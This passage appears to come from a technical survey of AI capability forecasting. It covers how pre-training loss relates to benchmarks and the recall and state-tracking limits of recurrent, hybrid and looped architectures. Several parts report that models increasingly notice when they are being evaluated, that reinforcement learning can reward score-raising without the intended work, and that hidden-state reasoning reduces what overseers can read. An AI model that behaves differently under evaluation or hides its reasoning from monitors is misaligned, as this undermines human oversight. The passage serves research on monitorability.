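Abilities can also change a great deal when loss does not. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the losses of his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) writes that pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. IT之家's Chinese report on the post, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

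| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both reasoning models. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass them until they can monitor their models better. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

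Pre-training loss and measured capabilities have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's pre-training loss was nearly flat. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. In 2026 the pattern reversed: loss began falling much faster, while two broad capability indices stayed on trend. METR researchers offered a hypothesis in a note of 5 December, which the Swedish site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model need not gain as much from writing at length.

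### From loss to conduct

It is even harder to forecast from loss whether a model is honest or follows instructions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In one family, the version with 6 billion weights was 17 per cent less truthful than the version with 125 million. This is presumably because larger models are better at predicting what people write, which is often false.

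Later training changed this. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, and most of the improvement came after training on human preferences. Knowing GPT-4's loss precisely would therefore have helped little in predicting how truthfully the finished product would answer.

By contrast, Anthropic's more recent automated misalignment scores improve as the pre-trained model gets larger. IT之家 lists 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. This might mean that stronger base models respond better to alignment training. But Kaplan cautions that the models have also become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which could lower the score without any change in how they behave elsewhere. Pachocki expects that awareness to increase further as loss falls, and today's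 alignment audits to work less well.

Kaplan also worries about how a limit on reducing loss would affect models' behavior. Developers who could not improve pre-training would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can reward a model for raising its score without doing the intended work. Pre-training loss would not reveal this problem because it is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

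## Recurrent layers in current models: what a fixed-size memory can and cannot do

A hybrid model can match or beat a transformer on pre-training loss and still fail at tasks that the transformer handles easily. Some of these failures follow from the formula that updates the recurrent layers' memory, so researchers can predict them before training the model.

### Making the recurrence linear

An ordinary GRU has to process each training passage in order because its gates and its candidate depend on the previous hidden state. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed this dependence. In their minGRU, the update gate and the candidate use only the current token:

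z_t = σ(W_z x_t + b_z)

h̃_t = W_h x_t + b_h

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

The candidate no longer includes the old state, so the reset gate has nothing to scale, and Feng and colleagues removed it. They also removed the tanh.

For each unit, the last line now has the form h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t, and the computer can work out every a_t and b_t before it starts on the states. Two updates in a row then reduce to one update of the same form:

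a_2 (a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1) h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

If one token multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds 0.05, and the next multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 0.2, the two updates combine into one that multiplies it by 0.45 and adds 0.225. One processor can therefore merge tokens 1 and 2 while another merges tokens 3 and 4, and the next round merges the pairs into fours. This method, called the parallel scan, finds the state at every position of a 100,000-token passage in about 17 rounds, whereas a GRU needs 100,000 steps. It would not work if the update applied a tanh to the old state, because two tanh updates cannot be merged into a single update of the same form.

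A minGRU has a third as many weights as a GRU when the input and hidden state are the same size, but its gate cannot respond to what is already in memory. A GRU can learn to close its update gate once it has stored a name. The gate in a minGRU layer depends only on the layer's current input, so any information it uses about earlier text must come from the layers below.

### From adding to overwriting

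The minGRU keeps one number per unit. The recurrent layers in today's large models keep a whole table of numbers, an idea that comes from linear attention. Without the softmax, attention would weight each earlier value v_j by the dot product of its key k_j with the current query q. The sum can then be rearranged:

Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

The part in brackets does not involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running table S, add v_t k_tᵀ to it at each token, and discard the individual keys and values. S stays the same size however many tokens the layer reads.

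Linear attention never removes anything from the table. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state-space model that can select what to keep, because its update depends on the current input. The version in wide use, Mamba-2, multiplies the old state by a decay factor a_t before adding the new item, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains. The factor lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes it afresh for every token:

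S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

(Mamba papers use other names for the key and the value.)

Gated DeltaNet can also correct a single entry. At each token, the layer

1. multiplies the table by a decay factor α_t;
2. uses the new key to look up what the table currently holds under it;
3. subtracts the result from the new value to get an error;
4. adds β_t × error × key to the table, where β_t sets how much of the error to correct.

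Written as one formula, this is

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The update is still linear in S, so training can run in parallel.

Suppose a text describes a red box with 3 coins and a blue box with 5. The key for the red box is (1, 0), the key for the blue box is (0, 1), and each value is a single number, so the table is (3, 5). Later in the text, the red box has 2 coins. Linear attention adds 2 to the old entry, giving (5, 5), so a later query about the red box returns 5. Mamba-2 with a decay factor of 0.5 gives (3.5, 2.5), which is now wrong for both boxes. Gated DeltaNet with α and β both set to 1 retrieves 3 for the red box, computes an error of −1 and corrects only that entry, giving (2, 5).

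The correction leaves the other entry unchanged because the two keys are at right angles. With only two numbers per key, a third key can't be at right angles to both. Suppose a green box with 1 coin gets the key (0.6, 0.8). The table returns 5.2 for it, so the error is −4.2, and the update turns the table into (−0.52, 1.64). The green box now correctly returns 1, but the red and blue entries are wrong. Real layers use longer keys. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used 30 heads per layer with 96 numbers in each key, so each head can hold up to 96 items without interference.

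*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) reports that this design learns to link keys to values better than Mamba-2 and clears its memory more flexibly than plain DeltaNet, which has no decay factor. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer in Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, refines the design. It gives each entry of the key its own decay factor, so a layer can forget some kinds of information quickly and keep others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

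### Which models use them

Nearly all large models with recurrent layers are hybrids that keep some attention. The following figures come from model cards, developers' papers, Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), a history of these designs from the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers to attention layers |
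|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 (January 2025) | Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention | 7 to 1 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 (2025) | Mamba-2 | More than 2 to 1 |
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | KDA | 3 to 1 |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | KDA | 69 to 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | KDA | 34 to 11 |
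| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | KDA | 69 to 24 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also uses Gated DeltaNet. For Granite, IBM says only that recurrent layers make up more than two thirds of the total.

Recurrent layers are attractive mainly because they use less memory than attention layers. In Olmo Hybrid, the state of a recurrent layer takes about 1 MiB however long the text is, while an attention layer with grouped queries would need 128 MiB at 32,000 tokens. IBM reports memory savings of up to 70 per cent for Granite.

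During 2026, developers also began to reduce computation in the remaining attention layers. Kimi K3's 24 attention layers attend to all the preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, a learned indexer selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, and those layers attend only to the selected positions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash use sparse attention in a similar role.

It is unclear whether the leading closed models have recurrent layers. Raschka's gallery of architectures covered 102 models in early September 2026, including open-weight models from OpenAI and Google, but had no entry for Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 or GPT-6.

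### Copying and exact recall

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-size memory limits how much text a model can repeat. Suppose a model reads a random string and then has to repeat it from memory. With a 10-bit state, the model can be in at most 1,024 conditions when it finishes reading, so it can produce at most 1,024 different answers. There are 17,576 strings of three letters, so it must get at least 94 per cent of them wrong. The same argument applies to every model with a fixed-size state, however many weights it has and however well its developers train it.

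A transformer can copy much longer strings with a simple method. It finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original, then writes the token that follows them there. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this reliably, as long as the string does not repeat itself too much.

For a large model, the limit in this proof is very high. By simple arithmetic, the state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each. A token from Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so one layer could in principle store about half a million random tokens.

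In practice, recurrent networks fail well before they run out of memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights to copy strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models to learn the task. In another experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined much more gradually. A string of 60 letters contains fewer than 300 bits, so lack of space can't have been the problem.

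They also tested models that other developers had pre-trained on ordinary text. Each model received a phone book in its input and had to give one person's number. The Pythia transformers did far better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba had lower perplexity on the text used for the comparison, so choosing between them by loss would have favored the model that was worse at lookup.

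Training seems to cause part of the gap. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared four kinds of linear recurrent layer, including Gated DeltaNet and KDA, with ordinary attention in otherwise similar networks. The recurrent models were especially weak at finding an earlier passage that began the same way as the current one, which the transformer's copying method requires. They learned to recall a good deal when trained directly on recall, but ordinary language-model training did not reliably teach them to.

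Adding a few attention layers largely solves the problem. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small models to read a list of zeros and ones and report the entry at a given position. On lists of 128 entries, a purely recurrent network using Gated DeltaNet got 68 per cent of answers right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A hybrid of recurrent and attention layers got every answer right. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers in a hybrid encode the tokens and compute the query, and the attention layers use that query to find the answer.

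Evaluators can also use this division to decide where to look for failures. If a few attention layers do nearly all the exact recall, a small change to them could badly impair it. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on chains of thought can break its long-range recall, and proposes a way to prevent this. K3.1 Pro also depends on its indexer. The 2,048 positions it selects are about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text, and if it misses the relevant ones, the attention layers cannot retrieve them at that step.

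Hybrids can still do well on long texts. Merrill, Li and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size, on RULER, a standard set of long-text tests. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 led 95.8 to 92.8. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led 76.9 to 70.9, and its score rose to 85.0 with a different method of handling positions, which the paper did not apply to Olmo 3. The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points therefore reflects changes in both architecture and position handling, and the like-for-like gain is 6 points. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers also look back over only a limited window, so the comparison is not with a model that uses full attention throughout.

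### Keeping track of changes

Remembering what a text said is different from working out what is true after a series of changes. A model has to do the latter to follow the ball moving between cups, a program that reassigns variables, or a chess game recorded as pairs of squares.

A simple recurrent network can use its hidden state to follow such changes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba, although it also reads one token at a time, cannot do this for texts of every length with any fixed number of layers. The same applies to transformers. The proof assumes a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, roughly that some step-by-step problems cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps.

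The difficulty comes from Mamba's decay factor, which can shrink what is in the memory but cannot swap two entries or flip the sign of one. This makes even a light switch hard to track. If 1 means on and −1 means off, each press has to multiply the state by −1, but Mamba's factor is always positive. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes a proof that Mamba, with numbers of limited precision, cannot tell whether a sequence of arbitrary length contains an odd or even number of presses.

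Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training networks to track rearrangements of five objects. A simple recurrent network with one layer solved the task at every sequence length they tried. Transformers, Mamba and the earlier state-space model S4 needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The state-space models often needed fewer layers than the transformer, so their recurrence helped somewhat. A modified S4 layer, in which each token could apply any linear transformation to the memory, solved the task with one layer.

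The delta rule allows a repair that needs much less computation. Standard Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, but letting β go up to 2 is enough for the layer to exchange entries. Suppose the red and blue boxes again hold 3 and 5 coins, and someone swaps their contents. The layer can use the key (0.71, −0.71), which picks out the difference between the boxes, and a new value of 0. With β at 1, the update removes the difference and leaves (4, 4), while with β at 2 it reverses the difference and leaves the swapped contents, (5, 3).

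Merrill, Li and colleagues tested the effect of this small change. Their models had to follow a short program that repeatedly reassigned five variables, then give the value of one of them. With the wider range for β, both the purely recurrent network and the hybrid were close to perfect at every length. Without it, at 128 updates, the recurrent network got 22 per cent right, about the same as guessing, and the hybrid got 36 per cent.

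In a harder test that required both skills, a program swapped a set of pointers many times, then used one of them to look up an entry in a long list. The repaired hybrid was almost perfect, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse as the programs grew. Without the repair, the hybrid got only 57 per cent right at 128 swaps, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Merrill, Li and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear lack this repair. Raschka describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, so it may have the same limitation. Evaluators can therefore expect that, without a chain of thought, these models will do badly on long series of swaps despite their recurrent layers.

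With this repair, one layer of Gated DeltaNet can alternate between two states, but counting through a cycle of three or more, such as the days of the week, takes at least two layers. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in one layer. A memory can follow a seven-day cycle by turning a pair of numbers through a seventh of a circle each day. An update with β at 2 is a reflection, and two different reflections combine to make a rotation. KDA already has a separate factor for each entry of the key, and these factors can supply the second reflection if developers let them go down to −1. The modified layer runs at 96 to 97 per cent of KDA's speed.

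Siems and colleagues also trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The modified and standard versions of KDA performed about equally well on language modelling, so a developer who looked only at those results would see little reason to make the change. The two versions differed in tests of tracking on sequences longer than those in training.

A layer that can represent the right update may still drift. The tanh units that Bengio and colleagues studied returned to a resting point after a small disturbance. A linear update that preserves its contents does not, so it preserves errors too. Siems and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that such errors can build up over long sequences and corrupt the memory.

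These limits all apply to what a model can do without writing down intermediate results. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that a hybrid can solve some tasks while writing down less, which would also leave less for people to monitor.

### When the record is complete but unused

A transformer with full attention never has to discard anything for lack of space, but it can still fail to retrieve the relevant information. Suppose the relevant passage has an attention score of 10 and every irrelevant passage has a score of 3. The softmax gives the relevant passage 92 per cent of the weight when there are 100 irrelevant passages, 52 per cent when there are 1,000, and only 10 per cent when there are 10,000.

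*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested whether models given a very large collection of documents at once could find the ones relevant to a question. With 1,000 passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions and web text, every language model scored above 95 per cent, but scores fell as the number of passages grew. BlockSearch, the paper's proposed method, lasted longest, but its scores also collapsed beyond about 500,000 tokens, roughly ten times the length it had trained on. A conventional search system that compares embeddings also got worse with more documents, but without a sudden collapse.

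The same paper examined MSA, a system with near-perfect results on "needle in a haystack" tests, where the model has to find one out-of-place sentence in a long text. Its performance dropped sharply on realistic retrieval, which is harder because a real collection contains many passages that look almost right.

Models can fail on harder questions even when the input length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. The closed models did quite well on several of the basic versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.

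Where the information appears in the text also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three made the least use of evidence near the middle of the text, even in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On another set of tasks, Jev's accuracy was 93.5 per cent on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 per cent on texts of around 20,000.

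A model's advertised context length is therefore a poor guide to its abilities. It is only a limit on the input, and retrieval and reasoning can each break down at a different length (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026). RULER no longer separates the best models well either, because most of their scores are close to the maximum (*Trained Agentic Context Management*, 2026).

*LEAPS* (2026) found differences between models that looked similar on tests of recall. It tested 30 models, including transformers such as Llama 3.1, hybrids such as Kimi Linear, and closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. On inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, the models' ability to track changes and learn patterns declined significantly as the inputs grew. Post-trained models often did worse than their base models, which no analysis of the architecture could have predicted. Outsiders don't know the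 architecture of the closed models, so they cannot tell how much it contributes to those models' failures.

### Predicting failures from the design

Zhong Yiran led the design of MiniMax-01 at the Chinese company MiniMax and was almost 99 per cent sure that linear attention would work at large scale, according to 李. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, put the chance at about half. A purely linear model with 15 billion weights performed almost as well as a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, as we would expect of a compressed memory. MiniMax added one full attention layer for every seven linear ones, and ran about 3,700 pre-training experiments before it trained the final model with 456 billion weights.

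On the benchmarks of the time, the hybrid looked as good as full attention. At larger scale, MiniMax (2025) found clear weaknesses in reasoning that combines several pieces of information in sequence. The company built a test for this problem and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on it. But it did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. It returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025, then switched to sparse attention for M3 in June 2026 because of the cost of long agent tasks.

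Developers can use the update formula and the list of layers to work out how much a memory can hold at most, whether one layer can swap two entries, and how many earlier positions a sparse layer can consult at once. They can also use them to choose tests, such as long lists of similar phone numbers for a purely recurrent model and long series of swaps for a hybrid without the repair. But they can't use them to predict the length at which a trained model will start to fail, which may be far below the theoretical limit. One purely recurrent network already made mistakes on a list of 128 zeros and ones, which would fit into eight 16-bit numbers. Developers also have to measure whether fine-tuning has damaged recall, whether the model overlooks the middle of a text, and how well it reasons in several steps.

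## Looped transformers and hidden-state feedback: computing more before writing a word

Hybrid models use recurrence mainly to save memory, but two other designs use it to let a model compute more before it writes anything. A looped transformer runs each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one. Hidden-state feedback feeds the numbers from the top of the network at one generation step into the bottom at the next, much as a classic recurrent network carries its hidden state from word to word.

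Looping and hidden-state feedback allow very different amounts of hidden calculation. Suppose a transformer with 32 layers has to follow a ball through a long series of cup swaps. If it runs through its layers four times, it gets 128 layer steps before it must write a token. With feedback, a calculation can leave the top layer at one token, re-enter the bottom layer at the next, and continue for as long as the model keeps generating.

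### From the Universal Transformer to 132 layers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) addressed a weakness of the original transformer, which often failed at simple tasks, such as copying a string, when the input was longer than any in its training data. Recurrent networks handled these tasks easily. The Universal Transformer applied one layer repeatedly, to all positions in parallel, and the number of repetitions could differ between tokens (Raschka). After each repetition, a small trained function produced a halting probability for each token, and the model stopped updating a token once the sum of its probabilities exceeded a threshold. The Universal Transformer beat standard transformers on a range of algorithmic and language tasks, including English-to-German translation, where it gained 0.9 BLEU.

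*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger looped model, with 3.5 billion weights. Of its only eight distinct layers, two process the input, four form the loop, and two turn the result into a prediction. With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 when r is 32. The loop starts from random numbers, and each round also receives the output of the first two layers, which keeps the calculation tied to the input.

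The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would later work with different numbers of loops. The gradient went back through only the last eight loops, which limited memory use. The first two attempts failed. In the first, every loop mixed the tokens together a little more, until the hidden state was the same at every position. In the second, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Rearranging the normalisation steps and using a much lower learning rate solved the problem.

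The finished model did benefit from extra loops. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it answered 42 per cent correctly with 32 loops and none correctly with a single loop. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, its scores levelled off after about eight loops. On difficult science questions, they levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, and after about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 solved examples.

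Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that went through the four middle layers only once. After training on 180 billion tokens each, the looped model got 10 per cent of the GSM8K problems right and the matching model got 2 per cent. But the looped model had done far more computation on every token, so we can't tell from this comparison whether loops are a better use of computing power than additional layers.

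### Ouro and Nanbeige

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 24 layers and 1.4 billion weights, and the larger has 48 layers and 2.6 billion. They began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number to four. A token in the larger model therefore passes through 192 layers.

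Ouro has a gate that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. If this is 0.1 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model would take its answer from the second loop. Under ordinary training, such a gate tends to end up always picking the last loop. Later loops predict better at first, so the gate gives them more probability, and they then get more of the training signal and improve further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded spreading the probability over all the loops. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to stop when another loop would barely lower the loss. Raschka notes that the released software runs all four loops before picking an output, so the gate saves no computation there.

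On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger Ouro base model scored 90.9 and Alibaba's Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights scored 62.3. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, Ouro scored slightly lower, with 74.6 to Qwen3's 76.6. The two models had different training data, so Ouro's lead in mathematics can't be attributed entirely to the loops. Ouro has fewer weights, but using its 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation per token as using 10 billion once.

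In more controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight with or without loops, but looped models were much better at tasks that required combining several facts. Geiping and colleagues' model fits this pattern. It scored 38 per cent on a set of science questions and 49 per cent when the prompt supplied a relevant fact, which closed much of its gap to a model with more weights and more training data.

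Reinforcement learning during post-training brought Ouro no significant gain, partly because fast text-generation software is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. Training ran normally when the number of loops was fixed at four, but it still did not help. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such small models had little left to gain after their earlier fine-tuning.

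*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model for agent tasks that applies its 22 layers twice. Two passes gave the best trade-off. According to Raschka, additional passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Training the looped model from scratch also worked better than converting an already trained transformer.

### What a loop costs

Looping reduces the number of weights a model needs but saves little else. Nanbeige's 22 layers applied twice take about as much computation as 44 separate layers. They also need as large a key-value cache, because the second pass produces different keys and values from the first. When Nanbeige's developers let both passes share one cache, the model got worse. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every additional loop lengthens the wait for each token and enlarges the cache in proportion, which can rule out using many loops on small devices. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B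 on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) ran the model on a computer with 32 GiB of memory. Even after several software repairs, it ran short of memory on agent tasks, and Halloran had to process the prompt in chunks to fit contexts 2.7 times as long.

Whether loops are worth using depends on how well the model would have performed without them, given the same computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 paper, *SMELT*, that made this comparison. Its looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. They were narrower to offset the extra computation and had extra experts to restore the number of weights. They needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less computing power to reach the same loss. This saving is useful, but much smaller than Ouro's results against larger models might suggest. Scale also matters, since in an earlier comparison of this kind a plain transformer beat the looped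 designs at the smallest size but lost much of its lead at larger ones.

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a few layers looped several times almost matched an ordinary transformer of the same total depth on addition, mathematics problems and similar synthetic tasks.

### When a loop turns into feedback

In a looped transformer, information can still return to the bottom of the network only as a written token. Geiping and colleagues tried two shortcuts that let it return in other ways, and neither required retraining.

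One method starts each token's loop from the final state of the previous token instead of from random numbers. The model then reaches an answer one or two loops sooner. Carrying state from token to token also makes it a recurrent network in the classic sense.

The second saves memory by reusing cache entries. If each token has room for 16 loops, the 17th loop overwrites the entry from the first. The next token's first loop then reads what the previous token's 17th loop stored. This means a calculation can pass from a late loop of one token to an early loop of the next, and so on through the whole text. On a test of conversation, a cache of only four entries did not lower the model's score, so a developer might well adopt this method purely to save memory.

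### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. As the model reasons, Coconut feeds the hidden state at the top of the network directly back in as the next input, in place of the embedding of a written token. The model can take several such steps without producing any text and then switch back to words for the answer.

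Training starts with written chains of thought and gradually replaces the written steps with hidden-state steps, beginning with the first. The loss applies only to the remaining text. Because the model doesn't choose a word between hidden-state steps, the gradient can flow back through the hidden states. Training therefore shapes them to help the later steps, without pushing them towards a form that people can read.

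A hidden state can represent several possible continuations at once, while a written step commits the model to one. Suppose a puzzle asks whether a chain of rules places one category inside another. The first hidden step can represent all the categories one rule away, and the next can represent all those two rules away. Hao and colleagues found evidence of this kind of search. Coconut beat written reasoning on certain logic tasks that required a lot of searching, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of steps.

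A later method, CODI, keeps the hidden steps closer to written ones. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model to give the right answer while matching, at particular steps, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. All these hidden steps take up positions in the context as written tokens do, but *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that loops don't.

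### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the written tokens and added feedback beside them. An ordinary transformer discards the top hidden state once it has chosen a token, and only the token returns to the bottom of the network. The new design combines the two:

input_t = (W_H h_(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

Here h_(t−1) is the top hidden state from the previous step, e_t is the embedding of the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The token acts as a gate on the hidden state. If one entry of W_H h_(t−1) is 0.8, a gate value of 0.9 lets 0.72 through, and a gate value of 0.1 lets only 0.08 through. Multiplying by the two matrices adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to generate a token.

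Wang and colleagues chose a gate because they feared the model would learn to ignore the hidden state if they simply added the two inputs, just as the model in Geiping and colleagues' second attempt had learned to ignore its loop. A small test of adding the inputs showed no sign of this problem.

Training has the same problem as in recurrent networks. Each input depends on the previous token's hidden state, so the tokens must be processed in order. The solution resembles the rounds of correction in Apple's ParaRNN. For the text "the dragon eats", the first pass works as in an ordinary transformer. The second pass feeds the first-pass state of "the" into "dragon" and the first-pass state of "dragon" into "eats". The third pass does the same with the second-pass states. Each pass runs in parallel over the whole text, and after k passes information has travelled k − 1 tokens through the feedback.

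Extra passes take more computation, so they were added late in training. In one schedule, the first 75 per cent of training used one pass, the next 22 per cent two and the last 3 per cent three, an average of 1.28. After the three-pass stage, the loss stayed flat for 30 steps of feedback, and the feedback was still stable after 1,000. Without that stage, the loss became unstable when the feedback ran for more steps than in training. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes are enough.

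The models had about a billion weights. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved after instruction tuning. The model with feedback trained on 400 billion tokens, which took as much compute as 600 billion would have without its additional passes.

| Test | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback model, feedback on | Standard transformer, 400 billion tokens | Standard transformer, 1 trillion tokens |
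|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The first two columns come from the same weights, so the difference between them, 0.7 to 3.6 points, is the effect of using the feedback. With feedback off, the model does about as well as the standard transformer trained on the same number of tokens, so the special training hardly harmed it. A fully fair comparison would need a standard transformer trained on 600 billion tokens, whose scores would probably fall between those in the last two columns.

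Before instruction tuning, the model also tended to write shorter reasoning with feedback on, as we would expect if it kept intermediate results in the hidden state. The effect weakened after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that those examples came from models that reason entirely in words, so this one learned to do the same. Raschka points out that they did not check whether adding layers would also shorten the reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that the gains hold in large models.

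### How to count hidden steps

Wang and colleagues say that their design does not make the total chain of computation any longer. But in a standard transformer, that chain has to pass through a written token after every trip up the layers. Feedback adds a second route from the top layer to the bottom, so a calculation can continue without passing through a token.

Opaque serial depth measures this difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points where readable text appears. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two such points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Without the size limit, a huge table of answers could replace almost any calculation with a single look-up.

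A tiny network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, and it replaces negative values with 0 after each hidden layer.

- In the first layer, every unit multiplies the input by a weight and then removes negative values. That takes 2 steps.
- In the second, every unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and removes negative values (1 step). That takes 4.
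- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3.

The depth is 9. Multiplications done in parallel count as one step, and adding n numbers takes about log2 n steps, so widening a layer adds very little depth, while adding another layer adds a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at their full context length, from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

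### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, and whether training gave the model a reason to use the text as people do. Sheffield and colleagues turned the second test into a rule. A model's output counts as readable if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, nearly every possible output is a token that got its meaning that way, and nobody has since changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Code and images count as human-understandable material.

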